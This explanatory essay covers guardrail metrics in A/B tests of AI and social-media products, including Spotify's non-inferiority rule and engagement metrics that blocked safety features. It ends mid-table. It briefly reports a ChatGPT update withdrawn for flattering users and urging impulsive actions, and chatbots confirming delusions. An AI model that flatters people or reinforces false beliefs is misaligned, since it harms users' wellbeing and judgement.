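# Guardrail and secondary metrics for detecting harm in online experiments with AI systems

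## What are guardrail metrics, and what does an online experiment measure?

An online controlled experiment, or A/B test, compares versions of a live product. A company randomly assigns some users to the current version (the control group) and others to a changed version (the treatment group), then compares outcomes between the two groups. It judges the change by a primary metric, such as revenue per visitor or the share of users who come back the next week. A guardrail metric is another measure from the same experiment that can block or delay the launch if it worsens, or if the data do not show that the change is safe enough, even when the primary metric has improved.

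On a website, the guardrail metric might be page load time. AI products also need measures of harm to people, which are harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that the company released in April 2025 after it did well in A/B tests, then withdrew within days because it flattered people and urged impulsive actions.

From here on, "guardrail" means a guardrail metric, but in AI the word can also mean a limit on how a model behaves. OpenAI used it this way in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when it promised more guardrails for honesty. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of AI sales agents, the guardrails are part of the software that every agent runs inside. A filter of that kind acts on a single conversation, whereas a guardrail metric is computed over thousands of users and has no effect until somebody reads it and makes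 a decision.

Web companies developed most of the practice. *Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Longbotham and colleagues, 2009) is an early survey and guide from Microsoft. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) draws on work at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, each of which ran more than 20,000 experiments a year. Separate safety measures are not unique to the web. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), by Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, compares guardrails to the safety endpoints of clinical trials, where a drug has to be both effective and safe.

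### Why random assignment identifies a cause

Subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users run into more of these problems and also tend to stay, so the correlation doesn't mean that crashes make people loyal. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, uses this example to show what goes wrong without an experiment.

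Random assignment removes this problem because every type of user makes up about the same share of both groups. This includes heavy users, new users, unhappy users and types that nobody thought to record. Holidays and competitors' launches also affect both groups alike, so the change is the only consistent difference between them.

Formally, let Y(1) be a user's outcome under the new version and Y(0) the same user's outcome under the old one. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), which we can't observe because each user gets only one version. We can, however, estimate the average of these effects over all users, called the average treatment effect. The control group's average estimates what the treatment group would have averaged without the change, so subtracting it from the treatment group's average estimates the average treatment effect. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous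 Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) gives two conditions for this estimate to be unbiased. There must be only one version of the treatment and one of the control, and one user's treatment must not affect another user's outcome.

AI products can make both conditions hard to meet. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) reports a test on a design tool that used each user's fixed ID to assign them to one of 1,000 buckets, which kept them in the same group across visits. Each group had 1% of users for the first four days, and then 100 buckets got the old method and another 100 got the new one. Partway through the test, the product's default mode switched to a newer model, so the result is an average over two somewhat different products. The second condition fails whenever users interact with each other, for instance if people in the treatment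 group use a chatbot to write messages to people in the control group.

### Noise, false alarms and missed effects

Two random groups will differ a little even if both get the same product. The standard error is the typical size of this chance difference, or how far the estimate would typically fall from the true effect if the company could run the same experiment many times. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the estimate. Across repeated experiments, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

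A test can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm, or type I error, is finding a difference when the change has no effect. Companies commonly accept a 5% chance of this. A missed effect, or type II error, is failing to find a difference that exists. Power is the chance of detecting a true effect of a given size, and the usual target is 80%.

The standard error is easy to compute. According to *Statistical Analysis of A/B Tests*, a chapter in Alex Deng's online textbook, one divides the variance of each group by the number of users in it, adds the two results and takes the square root. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in a share p of users, the variance is p(1 − p). With shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ users, this gives

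SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose 200 of 10,000 users in the control group and 240 of 10,000 in the treatment group report a chatbot's answer as harmful. The shares are 2.0% and 2.4%, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.0196/10,000 + 0.0234/10,000), or about 0.21 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to +0.81 points.

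Reports of harm rose by a fifth in this sample. The confidence interval just includes zero, but it also includes a rise of 40%, so a team would be wrong to read "not significant" as "no harm". If the true rise is 0.4 points, an experiment of this size will detect it only about half the time. Four times as many users would halve the standard error and raise the power to about 97%.

The formula assumes that observations are independent. One person may send a chatbot hundreds of messages, and those messages resemble each other. If a team assigns users at random but counts every message as a separate observation, the standard error it calculates will be too small.

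Even services with hundreds of millions of users can lack statistical power. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Najmi, 2016) explains that each observation carries very little information, so a company can be "data-rich but information-poor". Power also differs between metrics in the same experiment. In an example from *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023), a two-week test on 100,000 users can detect a 1% change in one metric but only changes of 3% or more in another. This matters for guardrails because teams normally size an experiment for its primary metric, and that size may be too small to detect an increase in a harm.

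Small tests also mislead in the other direction. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) criticizes a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors bought from the old page and 12 of 75 from the new one, a lift of 337%. The p-value was 0.009, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the change does nothing. People often mistake it for the probability that the finding is false, which also depends on the test's power and the share of ideas that really work. The paper estimates a 63% chance that this finding was false, given a power of about 3% and the generous assumption that a third of ideas succeed. At 80% power, the same calculation gives about 6%. A guardrail alarm in a tiny pilot deserves the same suspicion because the pilot is also likely to have low power.

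### Primary, secondary and guardrail metrics

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but base their decision on only a handful. Every metric other than the primary one is a secondary metric, and most secondary metrics only help the team work out why the primary metric moved.

Not all of these metrics should be able to block a change, because a metric can get worse even when the change is good. On Microsoft's MSN home page, a team moved a block of links higher up, and the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. Clicks on the block rose by 74% and revenue went up, but the share fell because the number of times users saw the block rose by 200%.

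Guardrails are secondary metrics that can block a launch. Dmitriev and colleagues describe them as measures that do not clearly indicate success but that the company does not want to harm significantly. Their standard example is page load time, where they expect small losses because almost any new feature slows a page slightly. Schultzberg and colleagues give an example from Spotify, in which a change aims to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are a guardrail, in case the music displaces them, and the team also watches the share of users whose app crashes. Spotify reserves the name "guardrail" for metrics with an agreed limit on how far they may fall and calls the others "deterioration metrics". Both kinds can count against a launch, so both are guardrails in the broader sense.

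Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* distinguishes the more serious error for primary metrics from the one for guardrails. The main danger with a primary metric is a false positive, which leads the company to ship something useless, while the main danger with a guardrail is a missed effect, which leads it to ship something harmful. The page also reports that teams roll back 42% of Spotify's experiments after guardrails detect a regression, but by its own explanation this figure includes experiments in which the primary metric simply failed to improve.

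A guardrail can be useful without stopping a change. When Microsoft tested extra links in the ads on its search engine, Bing, revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user experience got worse. The team then showed fewer ads per search to make room for the links. Kohavi and Longbotham report that the revised version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no net harm to users. Guardrails also help teams resolve issues with each other. At Airbnb, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), a change that fails a guardrail goes to the other teams it may affect for further analysis.

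### The overall evaluation criterion

A team can combine its metrics into a single number instead of judging each one separately. Experimenters call this number the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). The simplest OEC is a weighted sum, in which the team multiplies the change in each metric by a weight that reflects its importance and adds up the results.

Revenue alone is not a good enough criterion for Bing. In 2012 an employee's small change to ad headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. But a team that looked only at revenue could also raise it by covering the page in ads. Bing's criterion therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as sessions per user, which counts how often people come back. The number of searches would be a bad measure, because people search more when the results are worse. A good criterion must be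 measurable within a week or two and predict how the product will do over years. Schultzberg and colleagues doubt that a large company can always find one, because the research takes a long time, the business may be too varied for one number, and a complicated formula leaves experimenters unsure what their results mean.

A weighted sum also lets gains offset harm. Suppose a 1% gain in revenue counts for as much as a 0.5% rise in complaints. Then a 12% gain in revenue offsets any rise in complaints up to 6%. *Introduction and Motivation* gives the example of a cruise ship, where no improvement in the food should justify a reduction in passenger safety, and treats a very high weight on safety as equivalent to making it a guardrail. The two are equivalent only if the weight is so high that no gain the company could plausibly make would offset a reduction in safety. A guardrail has the advantage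 of making the limit explicit, so people can debate it.

### Checks on the experiment itself

The chapter *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020), from the same book, separates organisational guardrails, which protect the business, from trust-related guardrails, which signal when the experiment may be broken.

Sample ratio mismatch is the main example, and the chapter recommends checking for it in every experiment. If a company splits 100,000 users evenly but finds 50,600 in one group and 49,400 in the other, something is probably wrong, since chance alone produces a gap that large only about once in 7,000 experiments. The standard check is a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with the expected ones. Microsoft found a mismatch in about 6% of its A/B tests, and it compares a mismatch to a fever because both are symptoms with many possible causes.

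A gap of 1,200 users can bias the results because the missing users are rarely a random selection. Suppose a new chatbot model freezes in very long conversations and the system loses those users' records. The people who depend on the chatbot most would be missing from the treatment group's data, and the harm metrics would look better than they should.

The same fault can affect a single metric even when the overall split is fine. In another MSN experiment, links opened in a new browser tab, and the average load time of the home page, a guardrail metric, rose by more than 8%. This was a false alarm, because the page had not become slower. Users in the control group returned to the home page with the back button, which reloads a page quickly. Users in the treatment group didn't need to go back, so their average no longer included those fast reloads.

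### What companies test in AI products, and what harm can mean

The most obvious thing to test is a model update. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta tests every update to its conversational characters, typically on 10% of traffic per group for a week, with the breadth and depth of user engagement as the main measures of success. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tests replacement models for a coding assistant on random users of the VS Code editor, and checks each result against its target and a full scorecard of guardrails. The paper does not adjust its p-values for the number of metrics. With twenty independent metrics and a change that has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%, so someone has to judge which alarms are real.

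Companies also test the ranking algorithms that decide what a feed or a shop shows. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose changes to a recommender and guardrails flag the risky ones for human review. Companies can test a system prompt too, which is the set of standing instructions they place before every conversation. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes, but does not run, a trial in which one group of shoppers gets an agent that serves the buyer and another gets the same agent instructed to sell for the merchant. A company may also test whether to have an agent at all. *Selling in the Wild* randomised visitors on 100 shopping sites over 153 days, and on most sites a fifth of visitors got no agent.

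"Harm" covers very different things in these tests. Traditional guardrails mostly track problems with the product, such as crashes, delays and lost revenue. The measures in the proposed sales trial relate more directly to the customer, and include returns, complaints, unsupported claims and failures to disclose the full cost. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI describes another kind of harm, including risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. These are harder to measure because the user may not complain, and someone who likes being flattered may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

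A change may also harm only a small group of users. If 1% of users lose ten points on a measure of wellbeing and the other 99% gain 0.2, the average rises by about 0.1 points, so a guardrail on the average won't detect the harm.

Harm may also fall on people who do not use the product. A chatbot that encourages a user's anger at a colleague may leave the user satisfied and the colleague worse off. Unless the colleague also uses the product, they are in neither group of the experiment, so neither group's average includes what happens to them.

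## How can a secondary metric stop a launch when the primary result is positive?

A guardrail metric can stop a launch only if the company decides beforehand which results will count against a change. Spotify has published its rule for this, with proofs. Schultzberg and colleagues began in early 2020 by studying how the company's teams were already using different kinds of metrics. They turned that practice into a formal rule and worked out the sample sizes and significance levels it requires. Spotify's experimentation platform now applies the rule automatically and gives each team a recommendation on whether to ship.

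### Spotify's decision rule

Let δ be the true average effect of a change on some metric, with the sign chosen so that a positive δ is an improvement. For complaints, δ is the fall in the complaint rate. Each test compares a null hypothesis with an alternative hypothesis, and the team keeps the null unless the data would be very surprising if the null were true. Spotify calls a primary metric a success metric, and a team may have several. In the table, m is the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening the team has agreed to tolerate.

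| Metric | Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success metrics | Superiority | δ ≤ 0: the change does not improve the metric | δ > 0: the change improves the metric |
| Guardrail metrics | Non-inferiority | δ ≤ −m: the metric gets worse by m or more | δ > −m: the metric gets worse by less than m, or not at all |
| Success and guardrail metrics, plus some key business metrics | Deterioration | δ ≥ 0: the metric does not get worse | δ < 0: the metric gets worse |
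| Quality of the experiment, for example a planned 50/50 split | Sample ratio mismatch | π = 0.5: a recorded user is equally likely to be in either group | π ≠ 0.5: one group is losing or gaining users |

According to Schultzberg and colleagues, a team should ship the change if and only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. No quality test finds a fault. Besides the split, Spotify checks whether the two groups already differed before the change.
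2. No metric shows a significant deterioration.
3. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
4. At least one success metric shows a significant improvement.

A secondary metric can stop a launch because only the last of the four conditions is about benefit. No improvement, however large, can make up for failing any of the other three. Success metrics also get a deterioration test because a failed superiority test does not show whether the metric stayed flat or fell.

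### No evidence of harm, or evidence of no harm

Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes the two ways of testing a guardrail as opposites. A team using a deterioration test ships if it finds no evidence of harm, while a team using a non-inferiority test ships only if it finds evidence that any harm is smaller than the margin, so the same data can pass one test and fail the other.

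Suppose a company tries a new chatbot model on 200,000 users and keeps another 200,000 on the old one. The primary metric is retention, the share of users who come back the following week, and it rises from 40.0% to 40.6%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.155 points, so the result is clearly positive, at about 3.87 standard errors above zero.

The guardrail is the share of users who complain, and the team has agreed to tolerate a rise of up to 0.10 percentage points. In the control group 2,000 users complain (1.00%), and in the treatment group 2,100 do (1.05%). The standard error is

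SE = √(0.0100 × 0.9900/200,000 + 0.0105 × 0.9895/200,000) ≈ 0.0319 points

For the deterioration test, the team divides the rise by its standard error, which gives z = 0.05/0.0319 ≈ 1.57. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm only if z is at least 1.645, so it raises none here.

For the non-inferiority test, the team calculates the one-sided 95% upper bound, the largest rise still compatible with the data, as 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.0319 ≈ 0.102 points. This is just above the margin of 0.10. The guardrail fails and the launch stops because the team can't rule out a rise as large as the one it agreed not to accept.

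A platform that used only the deterioration test would have reported a strong gain in retention and no significant change in complaints, and would have recommended the launch. If the product has 100 million users, the best estimate is that 50,000 more users would complain, and the data are also compatible with 100,000 more.

The estimate of 0.05 lies exactly halfway between zero and the margin, so the data are as compatible with no harm at all as with harm at the limit. The two tests disagree because they place the burden of proof differently. How much this matters depends on the size of the experiment, as the same complaint rate and margin show:

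| Users per group | True rise in complaints | Chance of passing the deterioration test | Chance of passing the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | None | 95% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 0.10 points | 75% | 5% |
| 200,000 | None | 95% | 94% |
| 200,000 | 0.10 points | 7% | 5% |

With 20,000 users per group, the deterioration test lets through three out of four changes that raise complaints by the full margin. A team can make this test easier to pass by running a smaller experiment. The non-inferiority test lets through only 5% of such changes at any sample size, but with 20,000 users per group it also blocks about three quarters of the harmless ones, which gives the team a reason to collect more data.

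More data would not settle the example as simply as one might expect. If the estimate stayed at 0.05 points, about 220,000 users per group would bring the upper bound down to the margin. But at that same point the deterioration test, run at the 5% level, would raise an alarm, because the rise would now be significantly above zero. Complaints would have gone up, though by less than the team had agreed to tolerate. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that a change can be "inferior" and "non-inferior" at once in this way, and they run both tests on every guardrail to protect against margins that are too generous. Spotify uses a stricter significance level for deterioration tests, so the alarm would come somewhat later. Still, in a very large experiment this rule blocks almost any real worsening, and the margin hardly matters. (A team that extends an experiment after seeing the result also needs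 a test that allows for repeated looks.)

Deterioration tests remain popular because the team doesn't have to choose a margin and the test doesn't add to the planned sample size. Schultzberg reports that Spotify's teams commonly start with them and that almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year. He argues that a weak guardrail is better than none, which seems right as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence of safety.

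### Why extra guardrails cost power but not false alarms

Statisticians usually tighten the significance level when they run many tests, and Spotify does this for success metrics. Its rule requires only one success metric to improve, so each extra metric gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of metrics, so a team with five success metrics tests each at 1%.

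Guardrails don't need this correction because the change must pass all of them. Take a change that truly breaches the margin on one guardrail. To ship it by mistake, the team has to get a false pass on that guardrail, which happens at most 5% of the time. The change must also pass the others, and an extra requirement can only lower the probability:

Pr(all guardrails pass) ≤ Pr(the breached guardrail passes) ≤ α

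where α is the significance level, here 5%.

Even a harmless change must pass every guardrail test, and it can fail any of them by chance. If a company has five independent guardrails with 80% power each, a change that affects none of them passes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten guardrails, the probability is about 11%.

Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable miss rate, β, among the guardrails. If a company accepts a 20% chance of blocking a harmless change and has five guardrails, each can have a miss rate of 20%/5 = 4%, so each needs 96% power. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 20%, however the metrics are correlated. If the metrics are independent, a harmless change passes all five about 82% of the time.

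The success metrics can also fail by bad luck, so the full rule counts them as one more requirement and divides β by G + 1, where G is the number of guardrails. With five guardrails this gives a miss rate of 3.3% and a required power of 96.7%. Deterioration and quality tests also produce some false alarms. If α₋ is their combined false-alarm rate, the permitted miss rate for each of the other tests becomes

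β* = (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1))

For α₋ = 1% this changes the 3.3% to 3.2%, which is small enough to ignore in practice.

A simulation compared the corrections using five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality tests, with 100,000 repetitions for each setting. The simulated change improved every success metric and harmed nothing. When all metrics were independent, the rule approved the change only 25.5% of the time without any correction. A conventional correction of the significance levels alone raised this to 32.3%, and Spotify's full correction raised it to 85.9%. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the uncorrected rule approved the change 61.8% of the time, because the guardrails tended to pass or fail together. Real metrics probably fall between these extremes.

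### Do many guardrails block too many good changes?

The simulation supports the common objection that a long list of guardrails will stop improvements for no good reason. Spotify plans for a long list by running larger experiments. The number of users that a non-inferiority test needs is proportional to (1.645 + z)², where z is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.75 for 96%. Raising power from 80% to 96% therefore takes about 86% more users.

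CUPED, a method that uses data from before the experiment to remove some of the noise in a metric, can cut the required sample by around half, according to Rydberg (2026) in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*. It helps only as far as users' past behaviour predicts the metric, so it may do little for a metric based on complaints that most users never make.

Schultzberg and colleagues say that experimenters also reduce the number of users they need by leaving out metrics that require large samples. They object to this because, if decision makers look at the metric anyway, it still influences the launch without any control on the risk of error. They object less to giving a metric only a deterioration test, which they describe as a compromise between rigour and convenience that will still catch major regressions.

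More important for the objection, the power correction protects only changes that have no effect on any guardrail. Suppose a change worsens each of five independent guardrails by half its margin, and each test has 96% power when the true effect is zero. The change then has about a 52% chance of passing each test and only a 4% chance of passing all five, even though every effect is within the agreed tolerance. This strictness may be desirable for five measures of harm to users, but it makes less sense for page load time, where teams expect small losses. The margin for such a metric has to allow for the expected loss as well as noise.

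Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, roughly 12% of experiments find an improvement that can ship, while about 64% produce a result that can inform a decision. An experiment doesn't count toward the 64% if it finds no effect and lacks power on even one metric. These figures don't show how often guardrails stop good changes, because nobody knows the true effects of the changes that teams abandoned. The low success rate could reflect weak ideas, strict guardrails or both.

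### Veto, escalation or a weighted score

Read literally, "ship if and only if" is a hard veto. With a veto, the company knows the error rates in advance, and nobody can argue away a bad result after seeing how much the primary metric improved. Software can also apply the veto automatically, which is more useful when AI agents propose the changes, as in AgentX. But a veto treats an upper bound of 0.102 points the same as one of 1.02.

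In practice, Spotify is less strict than its formula, and people make the launch decision after the platform gives its recommendation. Rydberg calls a positive primary metric with a negative guardrail "a judgment call" and says the team should ask how large the regression is, whether it will last, and whether the guardrail is connected to what users value.

Airbnb built its system around stakeholder review. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* gives the example of a bookings team that stopped showing the house rules at checkout. Bookings went up, but guests' review ratings, one of the guardrails, went down. Stakeholders review such a result and decide whether the test may continue.

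InfoQ describes three conditions, any of which can send an experiment to review:

- The impact guardrail sets an escalation threshold, t, for each metric, as a percentage. If the estimated fall is larger than t, the experiment goes to review.
- The power guardrail requires the standard error to be below a set fraction of t, for example 0.8 × t, so that the experiment runs long enough to be informative.
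- The "stat sig negative" guardrail sends any statistically significant fall to review, however small. Airbnb can use it for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

These thresholds give weaker protection than a non-inferiority test because the impact guardrail uses the estimate itself rather than the end of its confidence interval. A change whose true harm is exactly t will therefore avoid review about half the time. If the standard error is at its limit of 0.8 × t, a harmless change will still go to review about 11% of the time.

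The chatbot example would pass all three conditions if t were 10%, equivalent to 0.10 points on a complaint rate of 1%. The estimated rise is 5%, the standard error is about 3%, and the rise is not significant. Airbnb's system would have let the launch go ahead without a review, but Spotify's rule would have stopped it.

Airbnb also sets a higher threshold t for experiments with lower coverage (the percentage of users included), because they would otherwise have to run much longer to meet the power condition. This is reasonable for a feature that only a few people will ever use, but harder to defend for a pilot of a change that will later reach everyone, because the pilot would allow a larger harm per person than the full test.

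The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stop about five of them. The other 80% go ahead, perhaps because most alarms are false or minor, or because reviewers accept real harm in return for a larger gain elsewhere, but the totals don't show which. PostHog adds that Airbnb runs thousands of experiments a month. If each had faced even one significance test at the usual level, chance alone would probably have produced more than 25 alarms, so the two figures may not count the same experiments.

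Escalation lets people use knowledge that the metrics don't capture. Its weakness is that the reviewers already know what the company stands to gain. A fall in review ratings is easier to excuse when bookings are up, and the reviewers responsible for bookings will argue for excusing it.

A weighted score removes this discussion by fixing the trade-off in advance. Suppose the chatbot team counts one additional complaining user as equal to the loss of three retained users. The score is then 0.60 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.45 points, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the two metrics are independent. This is significantly positive (z ≈ 2.5), so the team launches. With a weight of five, the result would no longer be significant and the team would not launch, so the decision depends on a ratio that few people could justify precisely.

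In a mixed design, a guardrail has a margin that grows with the benefit. The handbook of the software company GitLab gives the example of a team that sends more push notifications to bring people back to a product. For each 1% gain in sessions, the rate at which people turn notifications off may rise by no more than a set percentage. Such a rule suits an annoyance like excess notifications, where the people affected can opt out. For serious harm, it has the same fault as a weighted score, because it sets no upper limit. A fixed margin for the harm, with human review of the commercial metrics, avoids this problem and still leaves room for judgement.

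### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds?

At Spotify, the company and the team share responsibility for guardrails. Rydberg says the platform requires every experiment to include some global guardrails, such as app stability, and local ones for the part of the product under test. The experimenter usually chooses the margin, and Schultzberg and colleagues say experimenters commonly find this hard.

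Schultzberg thinks the difficulty is useful. In his example, a shop sets a margin of 1% on total sales, so it ships a change only if the data rule out a larger fall. He argues that the test improves decisions less than the discussion it forces about how much of one thing a team would give up for another. Rydberg sets the margin at the smallest regression that would be meaningful for the product and its users. He also insists on choosing guardrails before the experiment, because people who have seen the results will explain away any regression.

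Both pieces of advice assume that the team wants to find the right margin, but the team that sets it is often the one that wants to launch. A generous margin makes the test easier to pass (in the chatbot example, 0.11 points would have been enough) and shortens the experiment. The required number of users is proportional to 1/m², so halving the margin quadruples it. A team could easily start from the number of users it can get, calculate the margin that allows, and present the result as its tolerance for harm. It would be safer if someone accountable for the harm, and not for the launch, set the margin.

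The way a company expresses the margin can also hide what it means. A limit of 0.10 percentage points sounds small, but if 1% of users complain now, it allows a 10% increase in complaints, or 100,000 more people complaining in a product with 100 million users. This may be acceptable if they are complaining that the chatbot's answers are slightly too long, but not if the chatbot is encouraging people to stop taking their medication.

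For harms of that severity, a company may want to allow no increase at all. A non-inferiority test can't enforce this rule, because with a margin of zero it becomes a superiority test, and a change that has no effect on the harm will pass only 5% of the time, however many users take part. The company has to choose a margin above zero, and if the harm is rare, testing against a margin it could defend in public may require more users than it has.

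Small harms within the allowed margin can also add up, because each experiment compares the new version with the current one and every launch resets the baseline. If a company launches 20 changes and each raises complaints by 0.05 percentage points, the complaint rate doubles from 1% to 2%, although no single change exceeded a margin of 0.10 points. Rydberg warns about this accumulation in metrics that nobody watches. It can also happen with a guardrail if the experiments are too small to detect each increase.

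### When guardrails block a safer product

In the examples so far, the primary metric is commercial and the guardrail protects users. When a team tests a safety feature, the primary metric measures harm reduction, and engagement or revenue becomes the guardrail. The same rule that stops harmful launches can then stop a feature that protects users because it lowers engagement or revenue.

The best documented case is a series of Facebook experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", which Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad and moved those posts down in the news feed. The first version reduced the visibility of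 objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. Facebook internally summarized the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions."

The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The article does not call sessions a guardrail, but the metric acted as one by limiting how much harm the project could remove.

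A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no authority over decisions. But the account of this experiment doesn't depend only on those people. The reporters had also seen the internal summary, according to which the team tried something else because sessions fell.

Project Daisy, a plan to hide the number of likes on posts, is a less clear-cut example. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), tests on Facebook and Instagram found benefits for teenagers' wellbeing but losses in revenue and engagement. Facebook dropped the idea, and Instagram launched it in May 2021 as an option that users had to turn on. There were other arguments against it besides the commercial losses: users found it harder to identify popular posts,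 and teenagers made up a much smaller share of Facebook's users than of Instagram's.

A metric can also block a safety change before anybody tests it. In August 2026 George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team, testified in a lawsuit that several US states had brought against Meta, Instagram's owner. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports his account of "Take a Break", a feature that suggests a ten-minute pause after a long session. Only about two in 1,000 teenagers on Instagram used it. Instagram rejected a proposal to switch it on by default because it expected its core metrics to fall. Volichenko said people feared large declines that several levels of management would have to explain to their superiors.

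Other figures from the trial are higher, but still low. SBS reports that adoption of Take a Break was 1.8%, according to internal documents. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the company launches many features for safety and wellbeing and tries to improve them over time. Take a Break has been on by default for teenagers since Meta introduced separate teen accounts in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Meta later settled the case, agreeing to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). The settlement ended the trial before the court ruled on whether Volichenko's account was right.

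The allegations against TikTok come closest to describing a formal guardrail. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Georgetown University report that draws on internal documents released in US lawsuits, says that TikTok's leadership imposed "guardrail" metrics on safety features. The Hawaii Attorney General (2025) alleges that the company strictly limits any change, including safety changes, that could reduce the time people spend in the app. Kentucky's complaint, as described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, says that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" of its time-limit prompts for teenagers if they reduced usage by more than 10%. In the company's experiment, average daily use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes to about 107.

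When companies test a safety feature, they can avoid some of these conflicts by having people review a fall in engagement instead of letting it automatically block the launch. The reviewers can then compare the lost revenue with the harm prevented. But a time limit is supposed to reduce use, so the reviewers would still be counting its intended effect against it. If Kentucky's account is correct, TikTok would have reconsidered the design only if the prompts had reduced use much more than they did.

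## How is harm turned into a metric, and how small a rise can it detect?

The guardrail in the earlier chatbot example was a complaint rate, and complaints are easy to count. But people who come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they have a secret mission don't usually complain about the chatbot. To guard against this kind of harm, a company has to define it, find signs of it in the data, and compare the rate of those signs between the control and treatment groups.

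### What the available signals pick up

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, but for some harms, better ratings can accompany more harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

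Some of these conversations also contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it gave fewer thumbs-up than average, but users who had adopted a false belief still gave more. So ratings may pick up regret, but they will miss a delusion that the user still holds. (The data are observational, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.)

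A team that measures only user preference can also miss an improvement in safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In hard test cases about suicide and self-harm, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

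Complaints contain more detail than ratings, but they depend on the user recognising the harm and on support staff recognising the complaint.

A survey can cover things that never appear in a chat, such as sleep or quarrels at home. But if 5% of users reply and the new version changes which 5%, the two sets of respondents are no longer comparable, even though the company assigned users at random. To detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in a wellbeing score, with a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, a company needs about 31,000 answers per group, or roughly 620,000 invitations per group at that response rate. In its "Bad for the World" project, Facebook avoided the need for so many answers by training a model on survey answers and applying it to posts that nobody had rated.

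Experts can recognise a dangerous reply that the user was happy with, but they are slow and expensive, so companies mostly use them to check a cheaper method. That method is usually a harm classifier, a model that labels whether a conversation shows a defined harm. In Sharma and colleagues' classifier, a small language model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distortion of beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, 0.076% were severe.

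More than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. This check is lenient, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The first step also missed about 10% of the conversations that mattered. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. A guardrail on severe cases would need a stricter check at that level.

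### OpenAI's estimates for mental-health emergencies

The most detailed public account of such a measurement is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and the features of good and bad replies. For example, the guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that interferes with the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies and commenting on the approach.

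| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
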